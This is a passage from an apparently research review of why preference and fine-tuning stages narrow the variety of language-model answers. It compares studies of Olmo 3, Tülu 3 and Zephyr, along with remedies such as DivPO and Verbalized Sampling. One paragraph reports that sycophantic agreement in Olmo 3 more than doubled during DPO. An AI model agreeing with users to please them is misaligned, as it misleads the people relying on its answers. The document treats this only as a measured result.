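Another proposal is to change how the penalty measures distance. The usual KL divergence averages over the tuned model's answers, so the penalty rises little when the model drops a rare answer. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that other measures could help preserve variety when models are trained on checkable answers. GX-Chen and colleagues studied a penalty that averages over the starting model's answers and found that it too can leave a single dominant answer when β is low. In their analysis, the strength of the penalty and the sizes of the rewards matter more than the kind of divergence. Xiao and colleagues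 find that a different divergence doesn't remove the influence of an unbalanced starting model.

### Where each account expects answers to gather

If raters prefer typical text (typicality bias), the starting model's most probable answer should gain more probability than any other, whereas if they prefer moderate novelty, it should lose probability to less obvious answers. Other causes of collapse could produce other outcomes.

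| What training rewards | Where one model's answers gather | Whether different models agree |
|---|---|---|
| Typical text | On the starting model's favourite | Yes, if their starting models have the same favourite |
| Moderate novelty alone | Across many moderately unusual answers | Seldom |
| Moderate novelty, plus small differences in score | On one moderately unusual answer | Only if they share those small differences |
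| All good answers equally | Usually on the good answer that starts ahead | Often, if their starting models are similar |

The first and last rows predict nearly the same thing, so concentration on a familiar answer doesn't prove that raters prefer typical text, though it is evidence against a preference for moderate novelty. Parikh found that base models usually ranked the eventual favourite first among the leading one-word answers, as both rows predict.

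The river's dominance is especially hard to reconcile with the theory. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a rarer answer becomes more likely than a common one when its advantage in reward exceeds β times the logarithm of the ratio of their starting probabilities. Suppose a starting model uses the river 90% of the time and a particular fresher image 1% of the time. With β at 0.05, the fresher image needs only 0.225 more reward to become equally likely, which would require 56% of raters to prefer it. Even a mild taste for moderate novelty should therefore have displaced the river if training came close to its target. A defender of the theory could reply that the model wrote fresher images too rarely for training to reinforce them, or that they were usually worse in other ways. Both replies are reasonable, but they imply that raters' taste for novelty had little influence on the result.

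"Serendipity", which one base model never produced, fits the third row better. A preference for mildly unusual words might promote it, but that preference should promote "petrichor" and "ephemeral" about as much, so something else must explain why so many models chose the same word.

A direct test would compare the probabilities of many answers to one prompt before and after preference training. If raters reward typical text, the formula predicts

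log(p\*(y) / p₀(y)) = (α/β) × log p₀(y) + constant

for equally useful answers. A graph of each answer's change against its starting log-probability should then be a rising straight line with slope α/β. A taste for moderate novelty should produce a hump when the graph shows the change against distance from the most typical answer, with losses at both ends. Errors in the reward model should scatter the points in no particular pattern. The researcher would need a model whose developers have released versions from both before and after preference training, and would have to add up the probabilities of all the wordings of each idea. Otherwise, the graph would mostly show which sentences are short.

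## At which stage of training the narrowing appears

If raters' taste narrows a model's answers, variety should fall during preference training and not before. To check this, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved after each stage of training. Most companies release only the finished model, but the developers of Olmo 3, a family of open models, also published the checkpoints and the training data.

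### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, all descended from the same base model. The Think models write out their reasoning before answering, while the Instruct models answer directly. Both go through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Six others, called RL-Zero, skip SFT and DPO.

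The researchers used 15 tasks, from school arithmetic to story writing. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt, removed any written-out reasoning and converted the answers to embeddings. Their main measure, semantic diversity, is one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of answers. The table shows how much it changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
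|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7% | 93% |

Almost all of the Think models' loss of diversity occurs during SFT, before preference training. Their SFT data consist of about 2.3 million answers from just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct examples come from a wider range of sources, including several versions of GPT. Karouzos and colleagues think this explains the difference between the Think and Instruct models, because a model trained to imitate two others learns only the range of answers those two produce.

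The comparison is not a clean test of that idea because Instruct training started from the Think model that had already gone through SFT. The Instruct models therefore lost 62% of the base model's diversity before regaining 24 percentage points from the broader examples. DPO then removed 23 points.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. In the Instruct models, DPO reduced diversity most on tasks such as summarising news and predicting program output. Four tasks are closer to jokes and metaphors: writing stories, following general instructions, discussing contested topics and answering real users' requests. On these, the Instruct models had lost 47% to 65% of the base model's diversity by the end of SFT, and DPO removed another 2% to 15%. But DPO can only remove the diversity that SFT leaves. On contested topics it removed 11 percentage points, about a third of what remained.

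The RL-Zero result doesn't establish that reinforcement learning is harmless, because these models also changed much less in other ways. An AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with 97% for the finished Think and Instruct models. RL-Zero training didn't reward good stories, so there was little reason for the stories to change. When the reward did apply to the task, reinforcement learning could narrow answers sharply. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it reduced the Instruct model's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's, with no rater involved.

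Reasoning before answering does not explain most of the Think models' narrowness. When Karouzos and colleagues suppressed the reasoning, story diversity rose only from 0.20 to 0.25, compared with 0.54 for the base model. They report that diversity did not recover on any task, but in their own figures it doubled to 0.32 for summaries of Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.35, though the summaries became much worse.

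### Fewer mistakes or fewer ideas

Losing some of this variety does not harm users. Suppose a model solves a problem in eight of sixteen attempts and makes a different mistake in each of the other eight. If training removes the mistakes, the answers become more alike, even if the model can still use every correct method it could use before.

Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects on tasks with checkable answers by measuring diversity among all answers and among correct answers only. On GSM8K, diversity among all answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the finished Think model, while diversity among correct answers fell from 0.135 to 0.050. The second drop is about 70% as large as the first, so most of the narrowing was among correct solutions.

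The paper estimates this share overall at 57% to 64% for maths, 83% for instructions with checkable requirements and less than 10% for HumanEval, a programming test. These figures are rough. For MBPP, another programming test, the text gives 38%, but the published averages for the finished Think model imply about 65%. The measure also requires at least two correct answers to a prompt, which a weak base model will mostly produce on easy prompts, so the comparison uses somewhat different problems for each model.

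Stories and metaphors have no correct answers to check against. The judge's strong preference for the tuned models' stories suggests that some of the base model's variety was incoherence or irrelevance, but nobody has measured how much.

Wording can become more varied while meaning converges. For stories, a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished Think model. Semantic diversity fell from 6.9 to 2.6 on the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of dissimilar answers among the sixteen. Sixteen stories about a lonely lighthouse keeper, each phrased differently, could produce this pattern. Part of the rise in distinct word sequences may only mean that the base model repeated itself within a story and the tuned model did not. On maths problems and some summaries, wording narrowed along with meaning.

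### Preference training without human raters

According to the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), the DPO stage of Olmo 3 did not use human ratings. The developers built the preference pairs for the Think models using a method called delta learning. They paired answers by Qwen3 32B, a strong open model, with worse answers and always treated the Qwen3 32B answer as the preferred one, so nobody had to compare the two. They had found that further training their model to imitate Qwen3 32B made it worse, but training it to prefer Qwen3 32B's answers over worse ones improved it.

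The Instruct models used a larger mixture, which *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks down. It contained 125,000 delta-learning pairs, 125,000 pairs for which GPT-4.1 chose the winning and losing answers from those of 23 open models, and 10,000 synthetic multi-turn conversations. These add up to the roughly 260,000 pairs that Karouzos and colleagues report. People wrote many of the prompts, but none of these sources includes human judgements of the answers.

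Human raters' taste therefore cannot have directly caused either the 4% drop or the 23% drop at DPO. The answers these models were trained to prefer were labelled "preferred" only because a stronger model had written them or GPT-4.1 had chosen them. Human taste may still have had an indirect influence, since GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 32B probably learned some of their habits from human ratings. But raters' liking for moderate novelty would have to shape one of those models first, and then affect the answers it wrote or chose.

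Sycophancy is a useful comparison because people often blame it on raters who like to hear that they are right. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that the rate of sycophantic agreement in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 more than doubled at the DPO stage. Delta-learning pairs alone raised it more than GPT-judged pairs alone. This training contained no human ratings, so a habit that looks like the product of human taste can grow without them.

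### What the base model already favours

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that the narrowing starts even earlier, in the base model. Using the same 100 open-ended prompts as Jiang and colleagues, they first sampled 50 answers per prompt from Olmo 3 and from Tülu 3, another open model family with published checkpoints. The table gives the average similarity between a model's answers to the same prompt.

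| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that convergence is already well established after SFT. Most of the prompts with the most uniform answers at that stage also had the most uniform answers later.

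For Olmo 3 the conclusion seems right, but for Tülu 3 it depends on what counts as high. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of 0.70 between answers to the same prompt that gave different ideas. Tülu 3 8B is barely above that after SFT and well above it after DPO. The comparison is approximate because the 0.70 comes from a pool of many models. Fortier and colleagues have no base-model figures for these prompts, so the table can't show how much similarity SFT added.

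Their experiments with metaphors are more informative. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors that taught it the format "[topic] is a [image]". None of the 30 was about the topics they later tested (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used an image that might influence the results. For most topics, one image was still clearly the most common in the tuned model's answers, such as a river for time and a photograph for nostalgia. Averaged over the five topics, the most common image appeared in 39% of answers.

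They then added one metaphor per topic to the training examples and repeated the training. When the new metaphor used the image the model already used most, that image's share rose to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common image, the share reached only 1% to 12%. In the last version, they added invented food metaphors, such as "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon". The model trained on these examples several times but kept writing about rivers and never used a food image.

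A single example per topic is a weak intervention, though, and the sandwich did catch on once the researchers included five to seven copies of it. Commercial training sets contain millions of examples and can repeat an idea far more often, as with the thousands of training stories that paired Elias with a lighthouse. In Parikh's census, SFT made "serendipity" the favourite word of a model whose base version had never produced it. Examples usually strengthen what a base model already favours, but enough of them can introduce a new favourite.

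### How a prompt can narrow a base model

The third set of experiments involved no training. When Fortier and colleagues gave base models the plain opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the models produced varied metaphors, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of it, the models wrote much more like chatbots. Llama 3.1 8B compared time to a river 87% of the time. Olmo 3 7B compared it to a thief 85% of the time, and Qwen3 8B did so 76% of the time.

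Examples in the prompt had a similar effect, but only if they were conventional. After three well-known metaphors, 82% of the completions about time used a river. After three less familiar ones, which compared things to a library, a garden and a kettle, the river's share fell to 27%, and most of the other completions were spread over 26 images. A base model continues the text it is given, so a list of clichés makes another cliché likely. These results show that the base model can already produce a narrow set of answers in the right context. SFT may make a model behave as if it were always in that context.

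The base models' favourites don't fully predict the later ones. Olmo 3 7B favoured the thief under the assistant prompt, but in the paper's printed sample answers it uses a river after SFT, after DPO and in its final form. Training must have caused the switch, and the example answers used in SFT are the obvious candidate because the river already appears after that stage.

The winning image also doesn't seem to be simply the one that appears most often in the pretraining text. Fortier and colleagues report from a preliminary analysis that frequency in that text does not predict convergence by itself. This result is weak, because they give no figures and say elsewhere that they did not directly analyse pretraining collections. But it agrees with Parikh's finding that base models' probabilities predicted the leading one-word answers much better than word counts did.

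### The case against preference training

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, reaches the opposite conclusion, that DPO rather than SFT causes most of the collapse. The main evidence comes from three checkpoints of Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral 7B. Liu asked each checkpoint 200 factual questions, many of them about common misconceptions, and sampled ten answers per question. Liu then put two answers in the same group if they shared enough pairs of adjacent letters.

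| Checkpoint | Questions with only one group | Average number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0% | 9.28 |
| After SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| After DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 |

The evidence against DPO comes mostly from the middle column, where the increase from 1.5% to 4.0% amounts to only five questions. The average number of groups fell by about the same amount at both stages. Liu's measurements of next-word uncertainty support the conclusion better, although uncertainty about the next word is not the same as variety of ideas. The base model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens. That figure fell to 2.9 after SFT and 2.2 after DPO, so the larger drop came with preference training.

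Liu also found a much larger collapse in Qwen3-14B, where the share of questions with only one group rose from 1.0% in the base model to 28.5% in the finished model. Qwen's developers have not released a version from between SFT and preference training, so it is unclear from this comparison which stage was responsible. The share also depends heavily on answer length. On a subset of 50 questions, it fell from 32% to 8% when the limit was raised from 40 tokens to 200.

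Even if Liu is right about Zephyr, human raters did not directly cause the narrowing, because Zephyr's DPO stage used UltraFeedback, the dataset in which GPT-4 chose the preferred responses.

Other studies agree with Liu's on the role of preference training. Karouzos and colleagues cite a study of story writing that found the steepest drop in diversity at DPO, and Liu notes that Zhang and colleagues saw one measure of diversity fall from 20.8% to 10.8% after DPO. The experiment by Kirk and colleagues is still the strongest evidence that training on human ratings can considerably reduce diversity. In that experiment, summaries were much less varied after RLHF than after SFT alone.

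Kirk and colleagues' result doesn't show that the raters' taste caused the narrowing. They used OpenAI's TL;DR comparisons, the dataset on which Zhang and colleagues found the weakest preference for typical text, in one case barely distinguishable from none. The narrowing was large even though this preference was weak, which would be surprising if the preference were its main cause. As the previous section explained, optimisation can magnify any small difference in reward, and it would do so here whatever the raters liked.

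### Why the studies disagree

Two of the studies tested Tülu 3 8B, so it shows the disagreement most clearly. Fortier and colleagues found that its answers became more alike after DPO, with similarity rising from 0.71 to 0.80. Liu found that they became slightly more varied, with the average number of groups rising from 9.02 after SFT to 9.31 after DPO and reinforcement learning. Liu compared letters in short factual answers, while Fortier and colleagues compared meanings in answers to open-ended prompts. Both results could be correct if the model had learned more ways to phrase fewer ideas, as the Olmo 3 stories suggest. Applying both measures to the same answers would show whether the difference comes from the measure or from the questions.

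A model that loses most of its variety during SFT can lose little more in later training. Olmo 3 7B started DPO with more uniform answers than Tülu 3 8B and changed less, and the two finished with nearly the same level of similarity among their answers. The Think and Instruct models also took different paths but kept similar shares of the base model's diversity, 38% and 34%. The choice of example answers seems to affect the stage at which a model narrows more than its final diversity.

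This makes it risky to judge how strongly each stage can narrow a model by how much diversity is lost at that stage. DPO removed little diversity from the Think models, but it might have removed a great deal if SFT had left more. Applying DPO directly to the base model would help, but none of these studies includes that experiment.

Measuring from the base model can also exaggerate the effect of SFT. A base model asked for a story may write something else, so some of its measured diversity comes from off-topic answers. Any training that teaches it to answer the request will reduce that kind of diversity. Fortier and colleagues left base models out of their comparison of stages because getting a coherent answer from one requires a special prompt.

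### How much is left for raters' taste

In Olmo 3, DPO accounts for about 6% of the Think models' total loss of variety and about 35% of the Instruct models' loss. Since no human rated the pairs, raters' taste contributed nothing directly in either case. The percentages only suggest how much raters could influence variety if a company used human choices at this stage, and part of the narrowing would happen with any preference data. Companies that use more human ratings and stronger optimisation could see a larger drop at this stage, as Kirk and colleagues did.

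The answers that become more common during training also count against a theory of moderate novelty, because the river, the photograph and the shadow are conventional images that base models already favour under suitable prompts.

A defender of the theory could reply that raters' taste acts earlier, through the example answers. This can happen. Raters chose some of the examples used to train text-davinci-002, and OpenAI thinks its goblins spread partly through model-written examples. Olmo 3's example answers come mostly from other tuned models, whose developers may have used human ratings. Such influence reaches even the base model. *Olmo 3* reports that the developers inserted exercises written by an earlier chat model, OLMo 2 Instruct 32B, into some of the long documents used in the last stage of pretraining.

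Inherited taste plausibly explains "serendipity", which appeared only at SFT. It is a less plausible explanation for the river, which base models favoured even when the prompt contained a few familiar metaphors and nothing that suggested a chatbot. The explanation is also hard to disprove, because a rater's preferences could have influenced almost any example answer through several earlier models. Imitating two models would also narrow the answers even if neither had learned from ratings.

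An experiment could test whether models narrow during SFT because they inherit raters' taste from a teacher's answers or simply because they imitate those answers. Researchers would save one teacher model just before and just after preference training on human ratings, have both versions answer the same prompts, and fine-tune a separate copy of a base model on each set of answers. If the answers pass on raters' taste, the copy trained on the later set should favour the images and words whose frequency rose most during the teacher's preference training. If both copies narrow by the same amount and favour the same images and words, imitation is enough to explain the narrowing at SFT.

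## What happens when the reward or the prompt is changed

If raters' taste narrows a model's answers, training on a different taste should widen them. Several research groups have changed the reward, the prompt or the example answers, mostly to get more varied output rather than to find out what narrows it. Their results can help decide between explanations of the narrowing only where those explanations predict different results. A reward for rare answers should widen a model's output whatever narrowed it, so its success is weak evidence about the cause. The ordinary training that researchers run for comparison is often more informative about the cause.

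### Preferring the rarer of the good answers

Lanchantin and colleagues changed how DPO gets its preference pairs. When a reward model supplies the scores, developers usually take the highest-scoring answer in a sample as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected. Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) instead forms one pool of answers that score close to the best and another of answers that score close to the worst. It then prefers the most unusual answer in the good pool and rejects the least unusual answer in the bad pool. "Unusual" can mean that the model gives the answer a low probability, or that its words are rare among the other answers. The rest of training is ordinary DPO.

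In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was asked to invent a person, giving a first name, a city of birth and an occupation in JSON, a format that programs can read. The reward was 1 for valid JSON and 0 for anything else, so the choice of name didn't affect it. The researchers drew 10,000 answers from each model and divided the number of distinct names, cities or occupations by the number of valid answers. Multiplying this ratio by the number of valid answers gives the approximate counts in the last column. Online training collects new pairs as the model changes, while offline training collects them all at the start.

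| Model | Valid answers | Distinct values per valid answer | Distinct values, average of the three attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 45.5% | 24.1% | 1,100 |
| Offline DPO | 99.3% | 20.4% | 2,000 |
| Online DPO | 100.0% | 8.5% | 850 |
| Online DivPO, by word frequency | 99.8% | 54.1% | 5,400 |

The drop from 24.1% to 8.5% exaggerates the narrowing, because a model that gives fewer valid answers has fewer chances to repeat itself. Online DPO still narrowed the output, since it produced fewer distinct values from more than twice as many valid answers. Offline DPO produced nearly twice as many distinct values from about twice as many valid answers, so it shows little sign of narrowing.

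The reward for valid JSON didn't depend on anyone's taste in names. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that in online training, as a model's answers become less varied, so do the answers it learns from. This fits the drift that Sinha and colleagues described, in which the more common of two equally good answers gains probability faster. Earlier preference training may have helped to make Astrid the original model's most common name, given more than 10% of the time, but it doesn't explain why the JSON reward then increased the repetition.

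DivPO's success is harder to interpret. Ranking answers by word frequency adds crowding, because an answer loses when others resemble it. Ranking them by the model's own probability reverses typicality bias, and this also worked, giving 46.3% distinct values in online training. Since both versions widened the output, the result doesn't show whether it had narrowed because crowding was missing or because training favored typical text.

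In a second experiment, models listed five words that could appear in a story with a given title, and a reward model scored the answers. With one setting of the pools, DivPO's answers were 74.6% more diverse than those from ordinary DPO and scored 6.4% lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", sixteen answers from the DPO model used 31 different words, with "witness" in eleven answers and "global" in ten. DivPO's sixteen answers used 58 different words and had the same average score. For that title, at least, ordinary DPO lost variety that the reward model did not penalise.

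### Training on judgements of creativity

Keeping the training method and changing the question people answer gives a closer test of raters' taste. For *Creative Preference Optimization*, Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025) collected more than 200,000 human responses to over 30 psychological tests of creativity. At least two people rated each response. The researchers made 42,058 pairs from the English responses, matching two responses to the same prompt and treating the one with the higher creativity score as preferred. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct on a smaller set of the responses, then applied DPO to the pairs.

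Ordinary DPO on these pairs already outperformed existing models, including GPT-4o, which tended to score high on quality but low on novelty, diversity and surprise. So although DPO reduces variety in other experiments, it need not do so when people rate creativity. This favours the view that the content of the ratings matters. The result fits typicality bias, because creativity ratings could counteract a general liking for familiar text. It also fits the simpler possibility that raters who judge helpfulness aren't asked to consider originality.

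The comparison is confounded because people wrote all the responses in the pairs, whereas models write most of the answers in ordinary preference data. The models trained only with SFT had the lowest quality and no clear advantage on the other measures, so imitating the human responses was not enough by itself. But no control model learned from helpfulness ratings of the same responses. Such a control matters because ordinary preference training doesn't always narrow an already tuned model. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) reports that further preference training of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did not reduce the number of meaningfully different answers and sometimes increased it.

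Ismayilzada and colleagues then multiplied each pair's contribution to training by

λ_d × diversity + λ_n × novelty + λ_s × surprise + λ_q × quality

where the four scores describe the preferred response and the λs set their weights. This doesn't reverse any human choice, but it makes pairs with a novel winner count for more. Most of the resulting models beat ordinary DPO on novelty, diversity and surprise. People also judged the version without the quality term more creative than every baseline. That human test was small, with 320 comparisons divided among twenty pairings of models, or about sixteen for each pairing.

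None of this tests for a preference for moderate novelty. A creativity rating combines originality with how well a response works, and the researchers did not check whether ratings fell for the most unusual responses. Their novelty score is also unsuitable for finding a peak at moderate novelty, because it measures how far the variety of words within a response departs from the average in either direction. A response with an unusually uniform vocabulary therefore counts as novel.

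### Moving away from the usual answer without spreading out

The two predictions that matter most for optimal distinctiveness are about where answers gather and how widely they spread. Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) measured these separately in *Creative Priming*. They trained Qwen3-8B with two rewards that combine quality and diversity, then repeated the training with an added reward for distance from the model's original answers. For diversity, the method they call DGRPO rewards an answer for its average distance from the others in its group, while DARLING rewards it for the share of the group that a classifier considers different in meaning.

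They drew 64 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts. In the table, distance is how far an answer is from the nearest of 64 answers by the untrained model, and spread is the average distance between a model's own answers. Both use embeddings and run from 0 to 100.

| Reward | Distance | Spread | Distinct ideas in 64 answers | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 12.3 | 18.1 | 90.5 |
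| DGRPO | 14.1 | 26.0 | 37.1 | 87.5 |
| DGRPO plus distance | 25.6 | 34.0 | 33.4 | 77.3 |
| DARLING | 10.1 | 11.7 | 20.5 | 93.6 |
| DARLING plus distance | 24.7 | 18.0 | 28.1 | 88.4 |

The two models with the distance reward gave answers about equally far from the original ones, but one model's answers had nearly twice the spread of the other's. We therefore can't tell how varied a model's answers are just from how unusual they are.

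Stronger optimisation can push distance and spread in opposite directions. When Albalak and colleagues raised the number of answers in each DGRPO group from 8 to 64, distance rose from 25.6 to 33.5, but spread fell steadily. The number of distinct ideas ended at 24.5 and quality at 69.1. The model moved further from its earlier common answers but concentrated on fewer new ones, much as Parikh's models replaced common fruits with durian. This gives some support to the idea that a preference for novelty can accompany narrowing, although the narrowing happened despite a reward that also included spread.

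Format may account for part of these distances. The DGRPO models became terse, while the DARLING models wrote long answers with many headings and lists. These differences can separate embeddings even when the ideas are similar. The distance reward also keeps rising as answers become stranger, so it corresponds to a preference for extreme rather than moderate novelty.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

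Zhang and colleagues left the model unchanged and altered the prompt. In their method, Verbalized Sampling, they ask for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of a single joke. They reason that a tuned model gives its most likely reply to any request, which is one particular joke when the request is for a joke, but a list of different jokes when the request is for a distribution. They expect that list to resemble what the model learned in pretraining.

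The researchers compared the method with asking for one answer at a time and with asking for a plain list of five. They collected thirty answers to each of 100 prompts per task, scored diversity as one minus the average cosine similarity between answers, and averaged the scores over models.

| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
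| Stories | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
| Jokes | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |

Verbalized Sampling gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of separate requests. A plain list, without probabilities, produced 59% of that gain for stories, 66% for poems and 89% for jokes, so much of the effect comes from asking for several answers together. Asking for probabilities as well seems to add something. When people rated the variety of stories on a scale from 1 to 4, plain lists scored almost the same as separate requests (2.76 and 2.74), while Verbalized Sampling scored 3.06.

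Listing also raises the score by preventing repetition within each reply. Suppose a model gave the same five jokes in all six replies. Only 75 of the 435 possible pairs among the thirty jokes would match, so 83% would be different even though every user received the same list.

The most useful evidence about cause comes from Zhang and colleagues, who measured the diversity of poems from the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 at each training stage. The base model's diversity was 45.4%. With separate requests, diversity fell from 20.8% to 10.8% at DPO, a drop Liu also cites, which left it at 23.8% of the base model's level. With Verbalized Sampling, diversity stayed near 30% at every stage, and after DPO it was 66.8% of the base model's level.

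Preference training greatly changed how much the model's separate answers varied, but it hardly changed the variety the model could produce on request. Most of the variety that Verbalized Sampling did not recover was already gone by the end of SFT, and some of what it did not recover was probably not worth recovering.

Other experiments also find variety that ordinary requests don't bring out. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), 300 requests for a single travel destination produced two different airports, while one request for a distribution produced about 35. The entropy of those distributions was 3.97 to 4.25 bits, equivalent to 16 to 19 equally common destinations. In Albalak and colleagues' study, a second model wrote a short hint for each answer, such as an instruction to focus on one object that should not exist in the period. These hints raised the spread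 of answers from an unchanged Qwen3-8B from 12.3 to 20.6, and to 31.2 after the researchers trained the hint-writing model. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that requesting several sets of character names with probabilities cut repetition by 89%, even without their running count of used names.

These results agree with Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that wording can make a model less likely to use its most common metaphor. Being able to describe less common answers is still different from giving them. *CogGym* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro with people across many experiments, using a measure where 0 means a perfect match with the distribution of human answers. In text experiments, the median was 0.11 when the model stated a distribution and 0.29 when the researchers sampled its answers ten times. Ten samples can't represent a distribution well, so chance explains some of the gap. *CogGym*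 treats the stated distribution as the model's prediction of people's answers, and repeated sampling as a measure of how much the model's own answers vary.

The recovery doesn't show that typicality bias caused the narrowing or that Verbalized Sampling removed the bias. The prompt changes neither the ratings nor the trained model, which gives its usual joke again at the next ordinary request. Typicality bias predicts that less typical answers remain available, because it raises the probability of the most typical answer without eliminating the others. But a model that narrowed because of tiny differences in reward, drift between tied answers or imitation of narrow examples could also list five jokes. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare models that narrowed for known and different reasons.

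### Changing what the model imitates

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, studied narrowing during SFT, without any preference training. They trained base models of three sizes, then fine-tuned each on Tülu 3's example answers. To measure variety, they asked for stories beginning "Once upon a time" and had another model label eight features, such as the location, genre and main character's name. For the largest model, with 2.5 billion parameters, the average entropy of these labels fell from 8.56 before SFT to 6.88 afterwards.

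Their remedy separates the choice of subject from the writing. During pretraining, short tags precede each passage, such as "TOPIC: family relationships". During SFT, each example answer also has tags, but the model learns only from the answer. Given a prompt, the finished model first writes its own tags and then an answer that matches them. Because SFT has not taught it which tags to choose, its choice of subjects should stay about as broad as it was after pretraining.

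This raised entropy to 8.30 in the largest model, recovering about 85% of the lost entropy, with almost no change in performance on standard tests. The smaller models recovered about 73% and 56%. The full effect required both parts of the method. When the largest model answered without writing tags, its entropy was only 7.01. With tags in SFT but not in pretraining, the one-billion-parameter model reached 7.06, compared with 7.67 for the full method.

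Another of their experiments tests the cause more directly. They fine-tuned models on sets of about 200,000 synthetic stories, limited to 5, 14 or 48 equally common topics. After ordinary SFT, models trained on more varied examples wrote about more varied topics. This effect was much weaker in the tagged models. Limiting the topics was enough to narrow the output, so narrowing does not require raters' taste, and the experiment favours imitation as a cause. Raters could still have influenced the Tülu 3 examples used in the main experiment.

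Springer and colleagues also found that variety fell as they added more SFT examples, whereas *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that enough examples bring a model's variety to the right level. The results are compatible because the two studies used different examples. Springer and colleagues used Tülu 3, whose answers are less varied than pretraining text, so a model that learns them better becomes narrower. The second study trained the model on human answers and also compared it with them, so more training examples brought its variety closer to that of human answers.

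Its measure is the chance that two of a model's answers match, divided by the chance that two people's answers match. If the answers of two people in the same demographic group match on a survey question 30% of the time and two of the model's answers match 60% of the time, the ratio is 2. A ratio above 1 indicates mode collapse, and one below 1 indicates too much variety.

The researchers tested four small instruction-tuned models on three large opinion surveys. Before further training, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was already close to the human level, at 0.99 to 1.10. After training on about 3,000 human answers, the median ratio for every model on every survey stayed within 10% of 1. But a little training could move the ratio further from the human level. On one survey, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio reached 2.22 before it recovered.

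Random error can cause such narrowing without any bias towards a particular answer. Suppose people split evenly between two options, so two people picked at random agree half the time. If small training sets leave one model with a 70–30 split and another with a 30–70 split, the models' average matches the human split, but two answers from the same model match 58% of the time. The study's analysis shows that errors of this kind always push towards concentration, though a starting model that spreads its answers too widely can outweigh this effect.

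Some models did vary too much. On programming problems, the study compared the structure of model-written programs with that of programs people had submitted successfully. Programs from both Gemma models varied less than the human ones, and programs from both Qwen models varied more. Fine-tuning on human programs moved all four models towards the human level. The model-written programs had to be valid Python but didn't have to be correct, so some of the extra variety may have come from mistakes.

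These differences are evidence against any explanation on which tuned models must be narrower than people. They also show that developers can correct narrowness without changing anyone's preferences, though later preference training may undo the correction. According to the study, the best model under a reward with a KL penalty need not match the human distribution, so more data would not necessarily remove the difference.

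### Three tastes, one starting model

The missing experiment would train matched models on three sets of ratings that differ only in how they treat novelty. Researchers would start with an open model that has had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. For each of several hundred open-ended prompts, they would sample many answers, have people group them by idea, and pair answers of similar quality and length.

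A fixed rule would then choose the winner of each pair. In the typicality-seeking set, the more typical answer would usually win. In the moderate-novelty set, the answer whose distance from the most typical answer is closer to a chosen value would usually win. In the novelty-neutral set, the higher-quality answer would win even if the difference were small, and exact ties would be broken at random. All three models would train on the same pairs, with the same algorithm and values of β.

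The preferences also need to be equally strong, or one model might narrow more just because its ratings were more consistent. A realistic strength, judging by the HelpSteer result, is for the favoured answer to win about 59% of the time. As a control, another model could be trained on an equally strong preference for something irrelevant, such as the first letter of the answer. If it narrowed as much as the others, any consistent preference would be enough to cause the narrowing.

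Researchers would record both the effective number of ideas and the average distance from the starting model's most typical answer, since Albalak and colleagues' results show that one can rise while the other falls. They would also repeat the training with different random seeds and starting models to see whether separately trained models converge on the same answers.

If all three models narrowed by a similar amount, that would point to optimisation as the cause, with taste affecting at most which answers they settle on. If the typicality-seeking model narrowed much more than the neutral one and settled on answers like the river, that would strongly support typicality bias. The optimal distinctiveness explanation requires the moderate-novelty model to narrow more than the neutral one and to settle on the answers that commercial models repeat. However, the formula for the ideal tuned model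 predicts that this model should move away from the river and spread its answers over many less obvious images.

Training on fixed rules would show how each taste affects a model, but not which taste people have. To find that out, the researchers could ask human raters to judge the same pairs, train a fourth model on their choices, and see which of the other three it most resembles.
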